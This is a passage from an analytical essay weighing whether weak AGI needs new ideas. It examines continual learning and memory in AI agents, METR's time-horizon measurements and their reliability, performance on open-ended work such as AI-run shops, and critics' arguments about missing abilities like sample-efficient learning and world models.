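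The engineering argument would also be weaker if developers had to train models separately for every new kind of task, with no improvement on the kinds they left out. The first premise would then be false in the way that matters, since ordinary life contains too many kinds of task to prepare for one at a time. WeirdML V2 offers slight evidence of this, but results on ARC-AGI-3 mostly suggest the opposite.

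To show that engineering is not enough, a sceptic needs to find a particular ability that stays missing while everything else improves. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the clearest example was storing new memories, where both models scored zero. A flat loss curve would not be enough, because models can improve in other ways. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but reinforcement learning made the models more capable in the same years. One failed product would not be enough either, because it might just be badly built.

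## Memory and learning after training

People who argue that engineering won't be enough most often point to AI systems' limited ability to store new memories. Storing memories is one part of continual learning, which also requires improving from experience over weeks or months without losing earlier knowledge.

Suppose a woman starts work at a small accounting firm. In her first week she learns that invoices above $5,000 need two signatures. By the third month she can tell which of the partners' requests are really urgent. In the fourth month the firm moves to a new filing system, and she stops looking in the old folders. By the sixth month she drafts letters that the partners sign without changes. Nobody taught her most of this, and she couldn't write all of it down. An AI agent doing the same job could keep what it learned in its context window, in stored notes or in its weights.

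### Context, notes and weights

The context window is the text a model can take as input at one time. The model can use anything in it immediately and word for word, but space is limited. If the employee reads and hears 20,000 words a day, six months of work comes to about 2.5 million words, or more than three million tokens. Many leading models accept about one million tokens. When the window fills up, the scaffold has to drop or summarise the oldest text, and summaries lose information. Dwarkesh Patel complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025) that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

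Stored notes are files or database entries outside the model. The scaffold searches them and copies the relevant ones into the context window. They can last for years, and people can read, correct and delete them. But a note helps only if the agent finds it at the right moment. Dan Biderman co-founded Engram, a startup that trains models on companies' own records. He says in Training Data's *Memory and Continual Learning* that the main difficulty is knowing what to look for. For example, an agent has no reason to search for a rule about signatures unless it suspects there is one.

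Changes to the weights take up no space in the context window and affect every answer without a search. They can also capture patterns that nobody has put into words. However, they take a lot of computation to make and are hard to inspect, and a single outdated rule is harder to delete from the weights than from a file.

| What the employee learns | Context window | Stored notes | Changed weights |
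|---|---|---|---|
| What a client said this morning | Everything, until the window fills | Whatever the agent wrote down | Very little from one exposure |
| Large invoices need two signatures | The exact rule, while the text is there | The exact rule, if the agent looks it up | Usually the rule, after varied practice; perhaps not the exact figure |
| The filing system has changed | The change, beside older text that contradicts it | The change, if someone removes the old note | The old habit, until the next training run |
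| Which requests are really urgent | Some of it, from recent examples | The part that someone can describe or illustrate | Potentially most of it, given enough examples |

### Why new training overwrites old skills

Suppose the firm trains a model only on its own records. Each adjustment to the weights then reduces the penalty on those records, and the penalty doesn't rise if the adjustment damages the model's knowledge of chemistry or Finnish. Some adjustments do damage it, because the same weights serve many skills. Researchers described this effect in small networks in 1989, and it is now usually called catastrophic forgetting.

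A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how learning a new task can make a network forget an old one. The network multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. Its old task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, which it does with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The new task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only *a* affects that answer, so training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1. The network now gets the new task right but answers 3 + 1 = 4 on the old one. The network could do both tasks with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, but training on the new task alone doesn't change *b*.

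*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sorts the remedies into three groups. Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the two-weight network, alternating between the tasks leads to *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. The firm would mix its records with general text, but it probably doesn't have the text its model originally trained on. Another remedy adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to old skills. This protects the old skills but slows new learning. If the penalty holds *a* near 1, the new answer also stays near 1.

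The remaining remedy is to give the model extra capacity for new material, such as small add-on weights. In the common version, called LoRA, developers freeze each large grid of weights, train two thin grids, and add the product of the thin grids to the large one. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. Thin grids of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Developers can remove the add-on to restore the original model, but while it is in use it can still interfere with old skills.

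A company can also retrain the model periodically. Each month, it could start again from a clean copy and train that copy on all the company's records so far, mixed with general text. Damage from training would not build up from month to month. The model would learn nothing lasting between runs, so the agent would need notes to cover the current month.

### How much survives a series of updates

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured what happens when a model is trained on new facts one at a time and never retrained on the old ones. They invented twenty facts, one of which was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a LoRA add-on for a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and merged it into the main weights before training on the next. They then asked the model questions that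 required using the facts, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

After training on the same statement repeated many times, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen of twenty facts, compared with 46% after training on 24 varied examples per fact. Even the better method lowered the model's score on 100 general questions from 81% to 62%. A new employee might learn twenty facts in a morning, so this kind of training is unsuitable for an office assistant.

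In another test, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more. The model still answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact when they taught the later facts with varied examples, compared with 8% to 9% when they used repeated statements. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference. Much of the forgetting therefore depends on how developers prepare the new material, and they can improve that preparation.

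Forgotten facts also left traces. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept about 69% of the probability boost it had gained from training. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. These results suggest that the model had lost access to the facts more than the facts themselves, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover them. The facts they used also contradicted what the model already knew, so ordinary office rules might be easier to add.

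Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to the lists of numbers a language model uses to compute the probability that each token comes next. The model has one list per token, and forgetting came mainly from the lists for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. If a firm trains a model only on English invoices, for example, the lists for Finnish word fragments can drift. A one-line change to the optimizer, the part of the training program that sets how much the model's numbers change at each step, removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings without harming the new learning. In one test on Korean text, combining the change with replay removed about 80%. Repairing the lists after training recovered less than 5%, so developers have to prevent this damage during training.

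### Whether experience makes agents better

Continual learning requires an agent to keep old knowledge and to do later work better because of earlier work. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared adapting an agent through its context with adapting it through its weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one software library or correcting queries to one financial database. The model made 16 attempts at each task before it could learn anything from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

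Without learning, the model succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. Reinforcement learning on its own attempts raised this to 37.0%. Putting records of past attempts into the context window, without changing the weights, raised it to 49.4%, and combining the two methods raised it to 51.6%. Training the model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen the feedback lowered the average to 27.1%. For the first few dozen tasks in a new job, then, giving the model records of past attempts helps more than retraining it.

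Keeping records of past attempts in the context window also encouraged shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to split an electricity bill between housemates. With the records alone, it succeeded 10 times out of 16 and seldom checked its payment requests before finishing. With reinforcement learning as well, it checked much more often and succeeded all 16 times. Someone who has learned an office's routines can also stop checking the figures. Adding reinforcement learning to the best method of managing context gained an average of only 2.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance over five task orders, but it helped with all four methods tested.

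Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested larger commercial models. They ran each system twice on the same series of problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh each time, and measured how much of the possible improvement experience delivered:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40% without experience and 55% with it would have a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of a possible 60 points. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had an average gain of 25.4% across six kinds of work.

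One of the six closely resembles the change of filing system. The agent answers 40 questions about a database that has obscure labels and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the tables get new names. A system that learns should need fewer searches as it goes on and drop its old notes after the change. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often stuck to early mistakes even when the feedback showed their answers were wrong.

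They also concluded that plain context works better than software designed to manage memory. The results for ACE, a system that keeps a playbook of lessons, clearly support this. It cost the most of any system they tested and gained only 8.6%. The evidence is less clear for Mem0, which stores short memories and retrieves the most relevant ones. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2% and plain context gained 20.1%. The test also favours plain context, because each series has only tens of problems. Six months of office work would not fit in the context window, so the agent would need some kind of memory system.

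### What agents keep after days of work

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) presents 120 sets of five linked assignments, written by more than 50 professionals. In one set, an engineer maintains an old processor design, and the list of repairs from the first assignment comes up again in the fourth, a security review. An agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next. The paper reports results for 17 agents, each a different combination of model and scaffold. Each agent worked through all 120 sets in order with its weights frozen, but could keep notes and reusable procedures from one set to the next.

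The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments and 28 of the 120 full sets, running for 58.9 hours in total. For the median combination, the share of sets with no failed assignment fell from 62.5% after the first assignment to 8.3% after the fifth. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would show a similar drop, finishing five in a row about 9.5% of the time. The assignments also get harder, so the drop shows neither that agents forget nor that they learn.

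No run of the exam erased the agents' notes between sets, so nobody knows how much the notes helped. The scaffold did matter. The same six models completed 28% of assignments on average with a scaffold called Hermes-Agent and 17% with one called OpenClaw, though the two scaffolds differ in more than memory. The exam did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably score higher.

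These agents carried only text from day to day: summaries, notes and written procedures. After six months at the accounting firm, such an agent would still have the rule about signatures and probably a good checklist for closing the monthly accounts. It would know which requests are urgent only as far as its notes described them or gave examples. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that ordinary work gives agents enough feedback to learn from without changes to their weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments. Both can be right, since a partner's corrections may contain the lesson but the agent may record it badly or fail to find it later.

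### Patel, Engram and the case for a new method

Patel's essay of June 2025 is the best-known argument that notes are not enough. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at simple jobs such as cleaning up transcripts. His main complaint was that they never got better at these jobs the way his human editors had. He compared using written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next a note about what went wrong, so that no student would learn to play. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months on the job as well as a person would.

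The saxophone analogy works well for learning a new skill but less well for learning an office's habits. A beginner can't learn to play from a written note, but a professional can learn from one that a band likes short solos. Language models can already write letters and read accounts, so much of what the new employee picks up is closer to what the professional learns. Notes can also contain examples. Patel himself found that a model's suggestions improved within a session after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs. A scaffold could save fifty letters with the partners' corrections and put the ones most similar to each new task into the context window, which would capture more of the partners' taste than a list of rules.

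Two replies published with the essay considered the gap smaller than Patel did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. He expected companies to begin with crude methods, such as adding another training run every week and later every day. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people also learn by noticing what went well and adjusting, much as models do in reinforcement learning. He thought models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that both are differences of degree. He also thought simple extra training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made it easy to use.

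Patel still held this view in December 2025. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he asked why companies were paying to train models in advance on web browsers and spreadsheets if a system that could learn such things on the job was close. According to a passage on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, early versions of continual learning will arrive within a year, but reaching human level will take another five to ten years. Companies could reasonably train models in advance even if learning on the job were close, since a firm that hires fast learners still prefers those who already know how to use a spreadsheet.

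Patel has since moved his dates much closer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because he thinks AI will soon automate AI research. But he has not decided that current methods are enough. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". His forecast could still be right if a new method is needed, provided that AI helps to find it quickly.

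Engram's founders, Biderman and Jessy Lin, want to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model has the kind of company knowledge an employee builds up over several years. Lin argues that some associations can form only in the weights. An employee who hears about a colleague's project may remember a related one that nobody asked about, whereas an agent with notes finds only what it searches for. Biderman says that a trained model can use 100 tokens to answer some questions that take the best general models 100,000. The founders sell this service and don't give test results for a model that has worked with a team for months.

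They also say that new breakthroughs are necessary, but the tools they list are all already published: add-on weights, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, and training a model to imitate a better-informed version of itself. Biderman says that deciding what belongs in the weights and what belongs in notes is an unsolved problem. Solving it by combining these tools well would still count as engineering.

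### How close this is to an engineering problem

Developers can start now with systems that keep notes and are retrained monthly. They can also trace these systems' failures unusually well for neural networks, to causes such as outdated notes, repetitive training examples or the embeddings of unused tokens. The goal is clear for a short series of tasks, where anyone can compare a system's performance with and without its earlier experience. It is less clear for six months of office work, because a proper test would take six months and need people doing the same job for comparison.

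The returns from work on memory are still mostly unpredictable, much as those from work on reasoning were before 2024. Nobody has published a curve for memory like the one that relates computing to loss. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a formula for how performance grows with experience, storage and computing, but the formula does not have years of accurate forecasts behind it. On *Continual Learning Bench*, the most expensive system gained only about a third as much as the best one.

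Continual learning already looks like an engineering problem for habits that someone can state or illustrate. It is still unclear whether the same methods can produce the judgement an employee builds up over months. The experiments of 2026 were too short to show this, and those that changed the weights mostly used small models.

### Whether very weak AGI needs it

If "very weak AGI" means doing most of the one-hour tasks that ordinary adults can do, a system doesn't need lasting memory to qualify. A person reads about 15,000 words in an hour, or 20,000 tokens, which is around 2% of a million-token context window. An examiner can teach the system a card game at the start of the hour and test it at the end, and the rules will still be in the context. A definition that required lasting memory would also exclude adults who cannot form new memories.

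A higher standard, such as Shane Legg's minimal AGI, changes the answer, because it includes settling into a job. In the ten-ability score, a system earns points for memory storage by linking new information to old, remembering its gist and remembering exact wording. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows and searches of stored text as workarounds for missing memory. By that view, an agent that kept and searched perfect notes could still score close to zero on memory storage. A grader who accepted the notes would probably give the agent most of the points for exact wording, and fewer for adapting to one person's preferences.

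## Reliability on long and open-ended work

An agent that remembers everything a job requires can still fail at it, or succeed once and fail at the same job the next time. The most widely quoted measure of reliability comes from METR, the nonprofit that analysed OpenAI's loss figures. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which an AI system fails half the time.

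### How METR measures time horizons

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project, much like a newly hired contractor. METR rates most tasks by the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

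*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance. Like the *t* in Ngo's *t*-AGI, both horizons are measures of task difficulty, not of how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do.

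METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a 50% horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, just over three and a half hours for GPT-5, and five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The longest horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019, and about every 131 days from 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative.

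The longest time horizons are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much better established than any single figure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to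 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

虎嗅 gives GPT-6 Astra's time horizons as 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, but it probably has the wrong model. Twelve hours is METR's figure for Opus 4.6, which is seven months older than Astra, and the two are unlikely to have tied. 虎嗅 also describes the horizon as the time a model can work independently, a reading METR explicitly rejects.

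### What a constant failure rate would predict

If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by *h*, its 50% horizon. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then *p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*). Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t*/*h* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon is about 32% of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

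The table compares this with some measured horizons. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives those for o3 and GPT-5 on METR's older set of tasks. The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, made before METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter.

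| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 36% |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 7% |
| Constant failure rate | | | 32% |

For the three later models the ratio is well below 32%, so their success rate starts to drop on fairly short tasks and then falls slowly as tasks get longer. If Opus 4.6 had a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, it would succeed on 95% of one-hour tasks, but the curve gives 80%. If the constant rate were set to match that 80%, it would succeed on only about 5% of 14.5-hour tasks, rather than 50%.

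One possible explanation is that agents that get through the early part of a task have understood it and become less likely to fail. Another is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on the harder half of the tasks, and a 50% chance of failing in each 100 hours on the easier half. The failure rate is constant within each half, yet the overall 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is 44 minutes, a ratio of 15%. The agent soon fails on most of the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes on longer work come from the easy ones.

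METR's repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that much of the difference comes from a mixture like this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a uniform risk of failure would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. But the mixture may not explain all of the difference. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the first stretch of a long task resembles a short task. If it doesn't, a curve drawn across many tasks can't show how an agent's risk changes during one of them.

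The falling ratio in the table deserves less weight. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and it has revised its tasks and calculations since 2025. The curve is also approximate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that between about two and 30 minutes, a task's length hardly affects how hard it is for AI. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 fall in that range, so a slight change in reliability moves them a long way. By the same analysis, going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

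### Work without a tidy answer

METR's main set consists of self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Most jobs are messier. In a 2025 follow-up, METR gave an agent 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but human reviewers found that none of the passing code was ready to use without changes. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

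Astra's scores show a similar difference. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the problems have definite answers, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where it worked in office software and took roughly 40 minutes per task. On Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI also groups under computer use, it scored 59.3%, according to the AI software company Vellum. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and 53.6% on the two computer-use tests. Astra therefore improved by only six or seven points on computer work, compared with about 55 on the games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, though the scoring of those games exaggerates large jumps.

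Later models have not closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish, without human intervention, the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to them. In October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success varied widely by kind of task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of finished models.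 Programming is usually considered checkable work, so the lack of an automatic check can't be the only reason agents fail. Another likely reason is that work on a large existing system depends on knowledge missing from the request.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures to argue against forecasts based on METR's trend. Extrapolating that trend with Epoch's capability index gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). The internal results also show the same wide gap as METR's curves, with nearly even odds of success on tasks of two to four hours but 80% reliability only at 12 minutes.

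Naam is right that nobody should read 26.7 hours as the length of an office task that an agent will usually finish. But the comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR says horizons should vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and a factor of 133 is about two. Some tasks that researchers delegate may also be impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate however good the agents were.

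### Two shops

Running a business involves many easy decisions that no program grades. Huxiu (虎嗅) describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI agent ran on its own in 2026. The agent fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without accounting for the consequences, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

Anthropic published a more detailed account of an earlier and much smaller shop, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model found suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages. But it sold metal cubes at a loss, and when someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave employees a discount even though they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the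 discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

Later that year Anthropic tried again with newer models, better tools for tracking customers and stock, and a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before quoting. The shop then mostly made money. Engineers could therefore fix much of the earlier unreliability with fairly ordinary measures, some of them standard shop management. But the agent was still easy to persuade. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months later, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

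### Whether the gap is growing

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is good reason to expect such a gap, because reinforcement learning depends on scoring every attempt. Nobody can score a new research direction until someone has pursued it, perhaps for a year.

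METR's November update supports this view. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said this was no surprise. In June, METR (2026) had seen something similar in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on Fable 5.1, but limited this finding to verifiable tasks.

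The main reply is that agents are getting better at open-ended work too. At OpenAI, their success rate on delegated tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Part of this rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement. They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later.

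Both sides can be right, because a gap grows when both abilities improve but the stronger one improves faster. Percentage scores will be a poor measure of the gap from now on. The best models already score close to 100% on some of the hardest checkable tests, so any progress on open-ended tests will appear to narrow the gap, even if mathematical ability is growing faster than ever. Time horizons avoid that ceiling, but only if METR or someone else can find enough long tasks and time people on them.

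### Defect or missing ability

Unreliability on checkable tasks looks like a defect that shrinks with more work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. Some of the causes of failure are fairly well understood. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of tasks, but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came in the middle of a long history. They failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or repeated useless steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites other experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely, though a model that reasoned before each step remained fairly stable even after 100 turns. Training models to reason is a known method, and it seems to have removed much of the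 problem here.

A checker also lets engineers make an agent more reliable by running it repeatedly. If an agent solves a task half the time and a program can recognise the right answer, three independent attempts will produce at least one right answer 87.5% of the time. Repetition does not help with tasks the agent always fails, but later models have solved many of those. By January 2026, METR had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do.

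Without a checker, the agent has to judge its own attempts, and asking a model to reconsider can make it abandon a correct answer, so poor judgement also makes random mistakes harder to remove. It is still uncertain whether models lack judgement or only have weak judgement. A sceptic would expect METR's count of zero useful evaluations, but that is one task at one date, and models had scored zero on other tasks shortly before they learned to do them. The improvement at OpenAI and in Anthropic's shop suggests that models have some judgement but that it is poor. The case that they lack it would be much stronger if METR's count stayed at zero through several more generations of models while horizons on checkable tasks kept doubling.

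A weak AGI doesn't need enough judgement to design a useful evaluation of AI, since most adults couldn't do that either. It can also fail fairly often and still qualify. METR's skilled testers failed some of the tasks, and ErnestScribbler found that counting their failures would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Passing 80% of one-hour tasks seems a reasonable standard for a very weak category, although a system that only just met it would make a poor employee. At eight such tasks a day, it would get through only about 17% of days without a failure.

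The pattern of failures matters more than the rate. A system that fails one attempt in five at every kind of task is general but unreliable. If it instead always fails at the same fifth of tasks, its average is the same, but it lacks something those tasks require, so retrying won't help. Examiners can tell the two cases apart by giving each task several times and reporting how many tasks the system never completes.

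## The argument that an idea is missing

To show that weak AGI needs a new idea, a critic has to establish that it requires a particular ability, that current systems lack that ability, and that no combination of known methods would supply it. Most critics concentrate on the second claim, which is the easiest to support because anyone can publish an example of a failure. But later models often fix the failure, and the argument then rests on the claim that known methods are not enough. Critics also disagree about which ability is missing. They name at least five, and the case for each is quite different.

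### Learning from little data

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that the most fundamental problem with current models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*). He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model with excellent test scores will fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

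One objection is that evolution gave people a head start. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because her ancestors evolved the ability to see and move over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. But programming is too recent for evolution to have prepared people for it, and they still learn it quickly and reliably, so he infers that they have a better general way of learning. This is a good argument, though programming may draw on older abilities such as language and planning.

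Sutskever thinks people learn faster partly because they have a value function, which is a running estimate of how well a task is going. If a model's value function shows after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, the model can learn from that without waiting for a score on the finished attempt. But value functions are not the missing idea, because researchers have used them for decades and Sutskever says anything they can do is possible without them, only more slowly. He said he had opinions about what the missing idea is but couldn't discuss them freely, so outsiders cannot check whether someone has already published it.

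He predicted that 100 times more scale would make models different but would not transform everything. No one is publicly known to have tried an increase that large since. His complaint that models are less useful than their test scores suggest has held up well. In 2026 AI proved famous theorems but still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

His claim about generalization has held up less well. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th. By that test, GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count as generalization, unless it was trained on very similar games.

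### What inefficiency costs

People need far less practice than machines for most skills. The figures below are rough, especially for people.

| Skill | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Up to 100 million words heard by age 13 | About 11 trillion words, for Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | 110,000 |
| Driving | 10 hours, or about 300 miles | 20 million miles on public roads, for Waymo by early 2020 | 67,000 |
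| Dota 2, professional level | Perhaps 20,000 hours | 45,000 years, for OpenAI Five (2019) | 20,000 |
| 26 Atari games | About 2 hours each | 2 hours each, for EfficientZero (2021) | 1 |

Waymo drove many of those miles to test its cars rather than train them, so the driving ratio is probably too high. The Atari row shows that ordinary research can close a gap. DeepMind's 2015 program needed about 500 times as much play as EfficientZero to reach similar scores. EfficientZero learns to predict what the game will do next, and uses those predictions to try out moves without playing them.

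Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, counts the data in bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, for a total of 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which at four bytes each is 6 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count the child has received about twice as much data as the model. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so visual data cannot be the main reason that people learn language from so few words.

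For most purposes, the inefficiency makes training more expensive but is not a barrier. A developer pays for training once and can then run any number of copies. If training costs $5 billion and a billion people use the result, that is $5 each, much less than the cost of schooling them. But the supply of text is limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, only 20 times what Llama 3 used.

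Inefficient training becomes a barrier when the data does not exist, as with the habits of one small firm or a language with few written records. Whether it rules out weak AGI depends on the standard. It only makes the one-hour version of very weak AGI more expensive, because the context window can hold everything the system has to learn during the task. But it could prevent a system from reaching Legg's minimal AGI, because a new employee may see an important situation only once and still has to learn from it.

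### A model of the physical world

LeCun's own candidate for the missing idea is a learned model of how the physical world behaves. He worked on it for years as Meta's chief AI scientist, and left in late 2025 to start a company devoted to it. He argues that text omits most of what people know about objects, because nobody needs to be told, so he would train a network mainly on video. The network would predict a summary of the scene that leaves out details nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A system could then plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the action that would bring it closest to its goal.

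In a January 2022 podcast, LeCun gave the example of pushing a table, which also moves the objects on it. He said that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later, so text evidently contains more indirect evidence about tables than he thought.

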